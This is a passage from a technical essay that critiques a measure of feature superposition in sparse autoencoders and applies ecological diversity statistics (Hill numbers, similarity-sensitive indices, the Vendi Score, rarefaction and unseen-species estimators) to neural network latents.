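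Bereska and colleagues also tested the effect of dictionary size, a problem they compare to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three tasks, each requiring the network to decide whether four particular bits contained an odd number of ones. Then they fitted SAEs with between 32 and 1,024 latents. With a sparsity penalty λ of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew, though at λ = 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely. With λ = 0.01, F kept growing over the whole range, which they attribute to feature splitting.

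So F can be stable where richness is not, if the penalty is in the right range. That range is easier to find in a toy task, where the number of meaningful features has a known limit, than in a language model. Leask and colleagues were still finding latents with new information in much larger dictionaries for GPT-2 small.

F also changes during training. Some networks memorise their training examples and only much later, and suddenly, start getting unseen examples right, which researchers call grokking. Bereska and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs. F dropped sharply when the network began to generalise, as one would expect if the network replaced many memorised answers with a compact rule.

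During training, F correlated at r = 0.908 with the local learning coefficient, an existing measure of a model's complexity. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because it comes from saved versions of one network, trained from one random starting point, and successive versions resemble each other. Any two quantities that mostly fall during training would correlate strongly. The timing of F's drop is more informative, because the learning coefficient declined smoothly and marked the transition less clearly.

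### Pythia-70M

The study's only language model of ordinary design is Pythia-70M, a small open model with layers of width 512. Bereska and colleagues ran it on 20,000 short pieces of text and used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents each. F was highest for the MLPs, the parts of a transformer layer that process each token separately, and lowest for the attention parts, which move information between tokens. F rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones and rose again towards the end.

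The paper gives two different values for the peak, which is in MLP 1. The main text gives about 21,000 active latents there and an F of 5,600, while a figure caption gives a peak of 10,000 features, or 20 times the number of neurons. The main text also mentions a factor of 20, but this fits only the caption's count, since 5,600 is about 11 times the 512 neurons. The paper does not explain the difference. Either value implies a lot of superposition, but the two differ by nearly a factor of two.

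### Evenness depends on the formula

With richness and F both available, it is tempting to divide one by the other and call the result evenness. Unfortunately there are many ways to do this. *Evenness indices once again* describes the choice as bewildering and lists a whole series of formulas that run from 0 to 1. Two of them give very different results for Pythia's 5,600 effective latents out of 21,000:

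- Pielou's index divides the entropy by the highest value it could have, ln S, where S is the richness. This gives 8.63/9.95 ≈ 0.87.
- The ratio of Hill numbers, D(1)/D(0), gives 5,600/21,000 ≈ 0.27. Heip's index, (D(1) − 1)/(S − 1), is almost identical when S is large.

The latents are nearly even by Pielou's index but very uneven by the ratio of Hill numbers, because Pielou's index uses logarithms, which compress large numbers. For example, pooling a thousand copies of the community with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with no species in common, preserves the pattern of common and rare species. The ratio of Hill numbers stays at 0.64, but Pielou's index rises from 0.68 to 0.95.

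Pielou's index is therefore a poor choice for dictionaries with thousands of latents, where a very uneven distribution can still score close to 1. It also makes differences look smaller. If the caption's 10,000 is right and 21,000 latents were active, the index rises only from 0.87 to 0.93, while the ratio rises from 0.27 to 0.48.

A more radical response is to stop measuring evenness. Alroy (2025), in *Does Evenness Even Exist?*, argues that evenness is a problematic abstraction rather than something real. Alroy found that evenness indices and Hill numbers in ecological data depend too much on the dominant species and vary a lot between similar communities, and even between samples of the same community. Alroy recommends fitting a theoretical distribution to the abundances and comparing its parameters. For latents, this might mean comparing the steepness of the power law that their activations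 roughly follow.

Simulations in *The Usefulness of Evenness* show that samples tend to make a community look more even than it is, but estimates usually stay fairly accurate until the sample is less than about half of the community. This may not help much with language models, because the "community" is all the text a model might process and any sample is a tiny fraction of it.

### Is F a minimum number of neurons?

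Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the observed features without interference. If this were right, a layer with fewer than F neurons would need superposition to encode them, and ψ would measure exactly how much. The argument depends on several premises.

It assumes that each latent is one feature. The previous section gave reasons to doubt this, and the ten-way split in the table above raises F from 5 to 7.9 even though the network is unchanged.

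It also assumes that a latent's activation is proportional to its importance. Bereska and colleagues derive this from the SAE's training loss, stating in their appendix that, at the optimum, a latent's activation equals its match with the part of the activation vector that the other latents leave unexplained, divided by λ. But setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives an activation equal to the match *minus* λ/2, for a dictionary direction of length 1. With λ = 0.1, a match of 1 becomes an activation of 0.95, but a match of 0.1 becomes 0.05, so the penalty shrinks weak latents proportionally more. Activation is still a sensible measure of abundance, but the penalty does not make it the uniquely correct one.

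The step from entropy to neurons is more doubtful. Bereska and colleagues appeal to Shannon's source coding theorem, which is about sending symbols one at a time. It sets the entropy as the lower limit on the average message length per symbol. For F = 5,600 the entropy is about 12.5 bits, so 13 on/off neurons would be enough to label 5,600 equally likely alternatives. Getting to 5,600 neurons requires the further assumption that every alternative needs its own neuron.

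Even with that assumption, F is too small when the shares are unequal. Bereska and colleagues give the example of a network with 1,000 features, most of them rarely active, for which F might be only 50. But 50 neurons have room for only 50 directions at right angles, so the other 950 features must overlap with something, and overlapping features interfere whenever they are active together. Interference between rarely active features will be rare but not zero.

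The most serious problem is that F does not depend on which latents fire together. Suppose a layer has 100 latents, each with 1% of the total activation. F is 100 whether they fire one at a time or all on the same tokens. If the layer has 50 neurons and the feature directions are random, two directions typically have an overlap of about 0.14. When one latent fires alone with strength 1, each of the others picks up an unwanted signal of about 0.14, which a modest cut-off removes. When all 100 fire together at that strength, each picks up 99 such signals, some positive and some negative, which typically add up to about 1.4 in magnitude, more than the latent's own signal.

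The minimum number of neurons differs even more, and can be anything from 2 to 100 for the same F. If the latents fire one at a time and always with strength 1, two neurons are enough, because the 100 directions can be spaced evenly around a circle, 3.6° apart. The active latent then has a readout of 1 and its nearest neighbours have 0.998, so a cut-off of 0.999 identifies it without error. If all 100 fire together, with strengths that vary independently, the layer needs 100 neurons to keep the values separate.

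Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats latents as independent and that real features are often correlated. They suggest using patterns of joint firing to find latents that belong together, but their attempt, based on eigenvalues, could not detect more features than neurons.

One experiment by Bereska and colleagues does support the idea of F as a limit. They took transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence and compressed their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. F settled at about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. The networks kept working until the number of dimensions fell to about F, and below that their performance got worse and then collapsed. Bereska and colleagues suggest that this is because the features in these tasks are active on most inputs, which prevents superposition. This fits the example of the 100 latents, where F is the right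 answer only if the latents fire together. In a language model, where each latent is inactive on most tokens, there is much less reason to expect F to be a limit.

Proofs about the number of neurons a network needs give quite different formulas. Adler and Shavit show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing m features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons for a broad class of problems. For 5,600 features, that is about 220 neurons, up to a constant factor. Unlike F, the bound does not depend on how activation is distributed among the features, and it concerns computing with features rather than only storing them.

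### Comparing networks

These problems are less serious if F is used, as Bereska and colleagues recommend, to compare networks under identical SAE settings rather than to count features literally.

Identical SAE settings can still skew the comparison if the networks' activations differ in size. If one network's activations are twice as large as another's, its squared reconstruction errors are four times as large, but its total activation only doubles. The same λ is then half as strong relative to the error, and a weak penalty made F grow without limit in the parity experiment. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling the activations to a common size before training the SAEs. Rescaling matters most when the networks were trained differently, for example with and without adversarial examples, because training may change the size of the activations as well as the features. If a diversity profile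 shows that one network has the higher value at every order, the comparison doesn't depend on choosing order 1.

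## Similarity between features and the measurement of redundancy

Hill numbers, including F, depend only on the latents' shares, not on how similar the latents are. Three equally common latents have a Hill number of 3 at every order, even if two of them have nearly the same direction. Bereska and colleagues list this among the ways F can fail, because the entropy counts each latent as separate information even when several encode the same underlying factor. Detecting redundancy also requires a table of the similarity between each pair of latents.

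Leinster argues that ignoring similarity requires a judgement, just as measuring it does. He considers this judgement extreme, because Hill numbers are calculated as if different species had nothing in common. If some species resemble each other, the Hill number overestimates diversity.

### The Leinster-Cobbold index

In 2012, Leinster and Christina Cobbold extended the Hill numbers to include similarity. Let Zᵢⱼ be the similarity between species i and j, from 0 for species with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. The "ordinariness" of species i is its average similarity to an individual picked at random:

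oᵢ = Zᵢ₁p₁ + Zᵢ₂p₂ + Zᵢ₃p₃ + …

A rare species can be very ordinary if it resembles a common one. A Hill number is a mean of the rarities 1/pᵢ, and the Leinster-Cobbold index is the same kind of mean of 1/oᵢ:

D_Z(q) = (p₁o₁^(q−1) + p₂o₂^(q−1) + …)^(1/(1−q))

As before, the value at q = 1 is a limit, the geometric mean. If all pairs of different species have similarity 0, then oᵢ = pᵢ and the index is the ordinary Hill number.

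Suppose we measure similarity by cosine, two of the three latents have a cosine of 0.9, and the third is orthogonal to both. The two near-copies each have an ordinariness of (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.633, and the third latent has 0.333. At order 2, the index is one divided by the average ordinariness, or 1/0.533 = 1.875. It is 2.05 at order 0 and 1.96 at order 1.

The order-2 value is below 2, even though there are clearly at least two different latents, because the near-copies together outweigh the other latent. If the near-copies were identical, there would be two latents with shares of 2/3 and 1/3, which have a Hill number of 1.8 at order 2. The remaining difference between the near-copies raises this only to 1.875.

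The Leinster-Cobbold index does not change when two identical species are merged, so splitting a feature into identical copies does not raise it. The ten-way split described earlier raised the Hill numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2, but the Leinster-Cobbold index stays at 5 at every order if the five original directions are at right angles.

### Rao's quadratic entropy

Rao's quadratic entropy, an older measure named after the statistician C. R. Rao, is the average *dissimilarity* of two individuals picked at random. It is the sum of pᵢpⱼ(1 − Zᵢⱼ) over all pairs of species. For the three latents it is 0.467, and the Leinster-Cobbold index of order 2 is 1/(1 − 0.467) = 1.875. The two measures always rank communities in the same order when they use the same similarities.

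Rao's entropy hardly changes once there are many distinct species. The Simpson index, which Rao's entropy equals when all species are completely dissimilar, has the same weakness. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) make this objection to average dissimilarity as a measure of diversity in machine learning.

The most common measure of text diversity is the average distance between pairs, which is Rao's entropy for equal shares except in how it treats self-pairs. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested it against 20 other measures. They changed variety, balance or disparity in five steps, in simulated points and in Wikipedia text, and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Several measures did better than average distance on all three components. Disparity, the component that matters most for redundancy, was the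 hardest to measure.

### Redundancy as a ratio or a difference

The ratio of the plain index to the similarity-sensitive one measures redundancy, as does the difference between them. For the three latents at order 2, the ratio is 3/1.875 = 1.6 and the difference is 1.125. If the latents had no similarity to each other, the ratio would be 1 and the difference 0.

Dick (2023), in the *Supporting Information* to *Measuring Functional Redundancy Using Generalized Hill Numbers*, argues for the ratio. Dick compares three invented communities of equally common species. In each, five species are identical in function and the others are unique. If unique species have a similarity of 0, the order-2 values are:

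| Species | Plain diversity | Similarity-sensitive diversity | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 35.7 | 14.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 1.2 |

Interchangeable species make up half of the smallest community and only a twentieth of the largest, yet the difference is greatest in the largest. The ratio puts the communities in the sensible order. The difference is still useful at order 0, where it equals the number of species that could disappear without the loss of a distinct type, which is 4 in all three communities.

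Accounting for similarity can reverse which of two communities is more diverse. Leinster describes a count of butterflies in an Ecuadorian rain forest, with 196 in the canopy and 82 in the understorey below. At order 2, the plain diversities are 3.68 for the canopy and 3.21 for the understorey. With a similarity of 0.5 between species of the same genus, they become 2.43 and 2.84. Almost three quarters of the canopy butterflies belong to three species of one genus, so the canopy has a redundancy of 1.52, compared with 1.13 for the understorey. Similarly, the network layer with the higher F could have the lower diversity once the similarity between latents is included.

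Dick calls this ratio functional redundancy because ecologists often base the similarities on what species do. With cosine similarity, the same formula measures only statistical redundancy.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng propose a different way to combine similarities. For n equally common latents:

1. Put the similarity of every pair into an n × n matrix, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide it by n.
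2. Find the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the collection lies along each of a set of independent axes.
3. Treat the eigenvalues as shares, since they add up to 1, and calculate their Hill number of order 1.

If the latents have unequal shares pᵢ, we multiply each similarity by √(pᵢpⱼ) instead of dividing it by n. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) extends the Vendi Score to Hill numbers of every order.

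For the three latents, the eigenvalues are 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033. The largest represents what the two near-copies share, the smallest represents the difference between them, and 0.333 belongs to the third latent. The Vendi Score is 2.16 at order 1 and about 1.95 at order 2. At order 0 it is 3, because order 0 counts every nonzero eigenvalue equally, however small.

Low orders are poor at detecting near-copies. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generated images, where rare items matter. But they found that the score of infinite order was the most sensitive to duplicates.

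The Vendi Score can also distinguish collections that the Leinster-Cobbold index can't. In the coloured-shapes example from Leask and colleagues, a dictionary has a latent for each of the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes. If the directions for the colours and shapes are all at right angles to each other, two combinations have a cosine of 0.5 when they share a colour or a shape, and 0 when they share neither. Each latent's average similarity to the nine, including itself, is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/9 = 1/3, so the Leinster-Cobbold index is 3 at every order. The index is also 3 for a dictionary with three copies each of "blue square", "red circle" and "green triangle", because the average similarity is again 1/3. The Vendi Score at order 1 is 4.76 for the nine combinations and 3 for the copies.

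Friedman and Dieng consider this an advantage, and they seem right for this example. Each combination shares something with four others, but all nine are different. The Leinster-Cobbold index uses only each latent's average similarity to the rest, while the eigenvalues depend on the whole pattern of similarities.

At order 2, the Leinster-Cobbold index calculated with squared similarities equals the Vendi Score calculated with the original similarities. For the three latents, both are 9/(3 + 2 × 0.81) ≈ 1.95.

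### Effective rank and participation ratio

Researchers who study neural networks already use two measures of this type, effective rank and the participation ratio. Both are computed from the covariance matrix of a layer's activations. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances along the principal components, and dividing each by their sum gives that component's share of the variance. Effective rank is the Hill number of order 1 of these shares, and the participation ratio is the Hill number of order 2. If 70% of the variance lies along one component and 10% along each of three others, the effective rank is 2.56 and the participation ratio is 1.92, the same values as for a community of four species with those shares.

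Like the list of principal components they are based on, these measures can't exceed the layer's width, so they can't detect superposition. The same limit applies to a Vendi Score that uses plain cosine similarity, a linear kernel. The 16,384 × 16,384 similarity matrix of a large dictionary has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a 512 × 512 matrix, so it can have at most 512 of them. Friedman and Dieng use this kind of equivalence to save computing time.

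The opening example of three directions at 120° to one another illustrates the limit. Their similarity matrix, divided by 3, has eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the Vendi Score is 2 at every order although there are three features.

Effective rank remains useful for measuring how many of its dimensions a layer uses, which differs from how spread out the activations are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that measures of the two disagreed sharply on metaphors that language models wrote about twelve topics. Within each model, the metaphors about time were the least diverse of the twelve by Rao's entropy, but nearly the most diverse by effective rank and the most diverse by participation ratio. Most of them compared time to a river, so they were close together, but the small differences between them pointed in many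 directions.

### The choice of similarity function

The examples so far used plain cosine, which is reasonable for three latents. With thousands of latents, small changes to the similarity function have enormous effects. Consider 16,384 equally common latents with random directions in 512 dimensions. This dictionary has no near-copies, so one might expect almost no redundancy. These values follow from the formulas and the average overlaps of random directions, and are not measurements of a real network:

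| Similarity between two latents | Leinster-Cobbold index, order 2 | Redundancy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, with negative values set to 0 | 56.5 | 290 |
| Cosine squared | 496 | 33 |
| Cosine to the fourth power | 13,800 | 1.2 |
| 1 if the cosine is at least 0.7, otherwise 0 | 16,384 | 1 |

The order-2 index is one divided by the average similarity of two randomly drawn latents. The chance of drawing the same latent twice is 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. Two different latents have an average squared cosine of 1/512, or about 0.00195. The average similarity is therefore 0.00201, which gives a diversity of 496. If similarity is instead the cosine with negative values set to 0, the average is about 0.0177, and more than 99% of it comes from accidental overlaps.

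Each overlap is tiny, with a typical cosine of about 0.044 in size. Leinster suggests choosing the similarity z of two species by deciding how many species an equal mixture of them should count as, since the index gives 2/(1 + z). For z = 0.044 this is 1.92, so a single overlap barely lowers the count. But every latent overlaps by chance with thousands of others, and together these overlaps reduce the count from 16,384 to 56.5.

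The squared cosine also limits the index to the number of dimensions in the layer, here 512, because the order-2 relationship above makes the index a Vendi Score with a linear kernel. Any dictionary of 16,384 equally common latents in this layer would have a redundancy of at least 32 because it has 32 times as many latents as dimensions, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a discovery about the network. Raising the cosine to the fourth power avoids this limit and makes accidental overlaps almost negligible.

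A cut-off can remove all accidental overlaps. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) took real dictionaries of 8,192 latents for Pythia-70M, in 512 dimensions, rotated one at random and compared it with another. No pair of latents reached a cosine of 0.7.

However, a cut-off makes diversity very sensitive to cosines near the threshold. For the latents "blue", "square" and "blue square" from the earlier clustering example, the order-2 diversity is 1.29 with a cut-off of 0.7 and 3 with a cut-off of 0.75. Leinster uses the same pattern of similarities to show that the index of infinite order can jump. If only "blue" and "square" are present, in equal amounts, and the cut-off is 0.7, their diversity is 2. Adding even a tiny amount of "blue square" reduces it to 1, because "blue square" counts as identical to both. The Vendi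 Score can't be calculated for these three latents with this cut-off, because the similarity matrix has a negative eigenvalue.

Negative cosines also make the Leinster-Cobbold index unreliable, because it requires similarities of at least 0. If two of three equally common latents have opposite directions and the third is at right angles to both, the average raw cosine is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/9 = 1/9, which gives the three latents a diversity of 9. If the three directions are at 120° to each other, the average is 0 and the diversity is infinite. The average raw cosine is the squared length of the latents' average direction, so it falls to 0 whenever the directions cancel out, even if the dictionary contains many copies.

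Opposed pairs are common among the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied, so this problem arises in practice. Setting negative cosines to 0 counts such a pair as two unrelated latents, while raising the cosines to an even power counts it as one. The second result fits the view that the pair represents a single quantity that can be positive or negative. An even power above 2 therefore seems the most sensible of the simple options, provided the researcher also reports the result for random directions.

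Random directions may still set too low a baseline for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier study of language models' responses, which compared pairs of responses to the same prompt with pairs of responses to unrelated prompts. The median cosine for unrelated prompts was only about 0.11, but they found a median of 0.70 to 0.72 for responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt. Activations in a real layer don't fill the space evenly either, so latents for unrelated properties may overlap more than random directions do.

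### Diversity within and between layers

Similar features may occur in several layers of a network. Ecologists use three standard measures to describe diversity in a region made of parts. Alpha diversity is the diversity within an average part, beta diversity measures how much the parts differ, and gamma diversity is the diversity of the whole region.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the distinction with two forests that contain the same 50 species in equal amounts. In one forest every plot contains all 50 species, while in the other each plot contains a different single species. Gamma diversity is 50 in both, so a pooled count would not distinguish them.

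Leinster defines the three at order 1 so that alpha × beta = gamma. Beta is then the effective number of parts with no species in common. Leinster also defines a redundancy for the whole region, the effective number of parts over which a typical species is spread. If each forest has 50 equal plots, the values are:

| | Gamma | Alpha | Beta | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every plot has all 50 species | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
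| Each plot has its own species | 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Two layers that share one latent | 2.83 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the last row, the first layer uses latents a and b equally, the second uses b and c equally, and both layers have the same total activation. The pooled shares are 25%, 50% and 25%, which give a gamma of 2.83. Latent b occurs in two layers and the others in one each. Since b accounts for half of the activation, the weighted geometric mean of these layer counts is √2 ≈ 1.41.

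This redundancy concerns copies in different places, not the resemblance between species that the ratio of plain to similarity-sensitive diversity measures. Leinster interprets this redundancy as protection against the loss of parts, such as how much of a forest's diversity would survive if some plots burned down.

If every layer has its own SAE and each latent counts as a separate species, no latent occurs in two layers, so the redundancy is 1 by construction. To avoid this, the researcher has to either use a shared dictionary, like the one Ognev and colleagues trained for four models, or match latents between layers by similarity.

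The result also depends on how the researcher divides the network. Leinster shows that splitting a uniform part into smaller ones leaves alpha, beta and gamma unchanged but raises the redundancy. If a stretch of the residual stream carries the same features in the same amounts throughout, reading it at 24 points instead of 12 raises the redundancy from 12 to 24.

Copies of a feature in later layers do not protect against its loss, because the residual stream passes the feature from layer to layer. Removing it early also removes the later copies unless another layer writes it again. Forest plots are more independent, since one can survive a fire in the plot next to it. Measuring what each layer adds to the stream would therefore be more informative than measuring the stream itself.

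### Statistical and functional redundancy

Latents can overlap in direction without firing together, so even statistical redundancy is more than one quantity. Lim and colleagues compared each reproducible latent with its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The median correlation between their activations was at most 0.03, compared with 0.90 for matching latents in separately trained dictionaries. Near-duplicates were rare in these dictionaries, so the nearest neighbours may often have been only moderately similar. But feature splitting would also produce low correlations, since the latents from a split share a direction and divide the tokens between them.

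Latents in crowded regions are not necessarily worse, either. Lim and colleagues measured crowding by a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours, and found that crowded latents were *more* likely to reappear when they trained another SAE. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examined 10,000 latents from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and found almost no correlation (0.06) between a latent's highest cosine with any other latent and how reliably it fires on relevant text. A similarity-sensitive index gives crowded latents less weight, but this does not make it a filter for bad latents.

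Measures based on firing can mislead in the opposite direction. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) measures a dictionary's redundancy as the proportion of active latents that two tokens share, averaged over all pairs of tokens. With K latents active on each token and a large sample, this average is almost exactly K divided by the order-2 Hill number of the latents' shares of firings. It therefore depends only on those shares, not on how similar the latents are. If a latent splits into ten copies that fire on different tokens, the score falls even though the latents' directions have become more redundant.

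Two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.9 can have no functional redundancy. Suppose their directions are (0.975, 0.224) and (0.975, −0.224), and the next layer uses only the second coordinate. One latent then raises the next layer's input by 0.224 and the other lowers it by the same amount, so neither can replace the other.

Conversely, one latent can act as a backup for another even when the two have no statistical redundancy. Suppose some property of the input has the value x = 1. Latent A copies this value, a later latent B has the value ReLU(x − A), and the output depends on A + B. Normally A is 1 and B is 0. If a researcher deletes A, B becomes 1 and the output stays the same. A and B can have directions at right angles, and they never fire together in normal operation, so they have no statistical redundancy of either kind. B might not even appear in the list of latents, because it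 fires only when A is less than x.

Whole dictionaries can also be interchangeable for some purposes without having similar latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on between 5 million and 500 million activation vectors. Reconstructions from the smallest training set preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as those from the largest. But only 2% of the latents trained on 5 million vectors had a close one-to-one match in the reference dictionary, compared with 29% of those trained on 50 million. This shows that similarity between individual latents can reveal little about whether two sets do the same job, although the evidence concerns SAEs and not backups inside the model.

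A researcher could improve the similarity scores by basing them on the latents' effects. Ecologists sometimes score the similarity of two species by the share of their functional traits that match, and Leinster's formula accepts any such score. For two latents, the researcher could set each to zero in turn, record how the model's output changes, and compare the changes. This would separate the near-copies with opposite effects, but it would still miss the backup, because deleting B changes nothing while A is working. To detect that kind of redundancy, the researcher would have to remove A and B together and compare the damage with that from removing each alone.

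## Estimating the features a sample has missed

Every index so far describes only the latents that appear in a sample. The backup latent in the last example might never fire on ordinary text, and a latent that fires once in ten million tokens will usually be missing from a sample of one million. Ecologists face the same problem, because a longer survey of a forest nearly always finds more species. They deal with it by making samples comparable and by estimating what the samples missed.

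### Rarefaction

Rarefaction reduces a large sample to the size of a smaller one, so that the larger sample doesn't seem more diverse just because it contains more individuals. A researcher could repeatedly discard individuals at random and average the number of species left, but a formula gives nearly the same answer. If the reduced sample keeps a share s of the individuals, a species with k individuals disappears with a probability of about (1 − s)^k.

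For example, a sample of 10,000 individuals might contain 1,000 kinds, of which 200 appear once (singletons) and 80 appear twice (doubletons). Keeping a random half of the individuals would lose about 100 singletons, 20 doubletons and a few kinds that are more common. The sample should therefore count as having somewhat fewer than 880 kinds when compared with a sample of 5,000 individuals.

Comparing samples of equal size can still understate the difference in richness between two layers. Suppose one layer has 100 equally common latents and another has 1,000, and a researcher records 200 independent firings from each. On average the samples will contain 87 and 181 latents, so the second layer will look about twice as rich as the first when it is ten times as rich. This happens because the first sample includes about 87% of its layer's latents, while the second includes only about 18%.

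Reducing the samples to equal *coverage* solves this. Coverage is the share of the whole community's abundance that belongs to species already seen. The 200 firings from the second layer contain 181 latents and cover 18% of its abundance. In the first layer, 20 firings cover 18% and contain about 18 latents on average. Comparing 181 with 18 gives the correct ratio of ten. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud et al., 2025) uses equal coverage for this reason when comparing the variety of claims that different language models make.

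### Coverage and the next individual

Coverage seems impossible to measure, since it depends on species that nobody has seen. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, needs only the number of singletons f₁ and the sample size n:

coverage ≈ 1 − f₁/n

To see why it works, we can set aside one individual at random and treat the rest as the sample. The individual belongs to a species that the rest lack only if that species was a singleton, which has probability f₁/n. The next individual collected is in almost the same position, so the probability that it belongs to a new species is also about f₁/n.

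In the sample of 10,000 individuals, this chance is 200/10,000, so the coverage is about 98%. Wright and colleagues use a refined version that also includes the doubletons, but for a sample this large the two versions give nearly the same result.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives a much smaller example. A language model answered the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" fifteen times. It named six countries, one eight times, two twice each and three once each. The estimated coverage is 1 − 3/15 = 80%, so roughly one in five further answers should name a new country.

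### Chao1 and its lower bound

A sample with 98% coverage can miss more than 2% of the kinds, because the missing 2% of the abundance could belong to many rare ones. The most widely used estimate of the number of unseen kinds is Chao1, which equals the number of observed kinds plus f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. In the example, the added term is 200²/(2 × 80) = 250, which brings the estimated total to 1,250, so the sample would be missing a fifth of the kinds.

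The formula comes from a simple model in which a kind with an expected count of λ in the sample appears zero, one or two times with probabilities e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. For N kinds with the same λ, the square of the expected number of singletons, divided by twice the expected number of doubletons, is exactly Ne^(−λ), the expected number of unseen kinds. When λ varies between kinds, the formula underestimates the number of unseen kinds. Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues (2020) derive this from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality in *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator*. Chao1 therefore estimates a lower bound on richness, although chance can push it above the true value in any one sample.

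The true number can be far higher than the bound. Ten thousand additional kinds, each with an expected count of 0.001, would contribute about ten singletons and almost certainly no doubletons. A sample with 200 singletons and 80 doubletons could easily include ten such singletons, so the data can't rule out a community of more than 11,000 kinds. Rajaraman and colleagues call the problem ill-posed unless the researcher assumes that no kind is rarer than some limit.

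With that assumption, they could test the estimator on simulated communities of up to 10,000 kinds. They replaced f₂ with f₂ + 1 because the original estimator fails when a sample has no doubletons. The modified estimator approached the true richness faster than a plain count did in all four types of community. A more complicated estimator did better still in all but the perfectly even community.

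### Why errors in singletons matter

Chao1 depends heavily on singletons, which are the observations most likely to be wrong. If 20 of the 200 singletons are mistakes, such as activations that barely exceed the cut-off, the sample has only 980 kinds and 180 singletons. The estimated number of unseen kinds then falls from 250 to about 203. The formula squares the number of singletons, so a 10% error in that number becomes a 19% error in the estimate of unseen kinds. Errors in common kinds matter much less, since a kind with 500 sightings can lose one without changing the estimate.

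Vipulanandan and colleagues call an estimate fragile when singletons make up a large share of the kinds seen. The share is 20% in the sample of 1,000 kinds and 50% among the six countries. To correct for this, they move the estimate towards the middle of its possible range, and move it further when the share is high. In 360 experiments on synthetic data and word counts, the correction helped mainly with small samples that had many singletons.

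### Predicting a larger sample

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, separates the question of how many species exist from the question of how many a further survey will find. The second is easier. If the further survey is t times as large as the first, the Good-Toulmin estimate of the number of new species is

t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − t⁴ f₄ + …

where f₃ is the number of species seen three times, and so on. With a tenth more data, the sample of 1,000 kinds should gain 20 − 0.8, or about 19. For the language model's fifteen answers, five more should bring 1 − 0.22 ≈ 0.78 new countries. Vipulanandan and colleagues list 1.00, which is the first term alone.

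The powers of t make the forecast unstable when the further survey is larger than the original. With t = 3, a species seen seven times adds 3⁷ = 2,187 to the forecast, and a species seen eight times subtracts 3⁸ = 6,561. One more sighting of a species already seen seven times therefore lowers the forecast by 8,748, compared with 2 at t = 1.

Eriksson proves that when the sample is no more than doubled, the worst-case squared error of the Good-Toulmin estimate is at most twice the lowest that any method can achieve. For larger increases, researchers have to damp the higher terms of the series, which makes the forecast steadier but biased. Even then, how far such methods can forecast grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, and forecasting further requires an assumption about the rare species.

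Under the usual assumption of a power law, Eriksson recommends estimating that a sample c times as large contains c^(f₁/S) times as many species, where S is the number seen so far. For the sample of 1,000 kinds the exponent is 0.2, so a hundred times as much data would contain about 2,500 kinds. That is twice the Chao1 estimate from the same counts, and it would keep rising with more data. This rule can't hold indefinitely for SAE latents, because the rarest latents fire less often than a power law predicts and a dictionary has a fixed size.

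### More text or more dictionaries

Everything so far assumes that the researcher knows what they are sampling. They can sample latents in at least two ways, by running the same SAE on more text or by training more SAEs on the same layer.

Sampling more text reveals latents that fire rarely, but the count can never exceed the size of the dictionary. It can therefore approach a limit that has little to do with the network. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on one layer of Pythia-70M. When each token could activate 64 latents, 0.17% of the dictionary never fired, and when each could activate 256, 69.3% never fired. The count would level off near 8,180 latents for the first SAE and near 2,500 for the second, although both were trained on the same layer.

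New training runs and larger dictionaries can find latents that the original dictionary lacks, though some of the additions result from feature splitting. In such a survey, each SAE is a sampling unit, like a plot of forest, and a species is a group of matching latents from different SAEs.

Rarity across tokens is different from rarity across SAEs. A latent might fire on only one token in a million and still appear in every SAE trained. An estimate of how many new features more text would reveal therefore can't be used to predict how many another SAE would reveal.

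### Tokens, documents and feature allocation

The formulas for coverage and Chao1 assume that individuals are sampled independently, but firings are not independent, because many latents fire on the same token and neighbouring tokens are related.

Feature models, also called feature-allocation models, are statistical models for observations that can each show several features at once, where a feature is any property an observation displays. *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) describes the most popular of them, the Bernoulli product model, which gives each feature j its own probability pⱼ of appearing in an observation. This model has been useful for counting genetic variants, since every genome contains many. Its missing mass is the sum of pⱼ over the unseen features, which is the expected number of new features in the next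 observation and can exceed 1.

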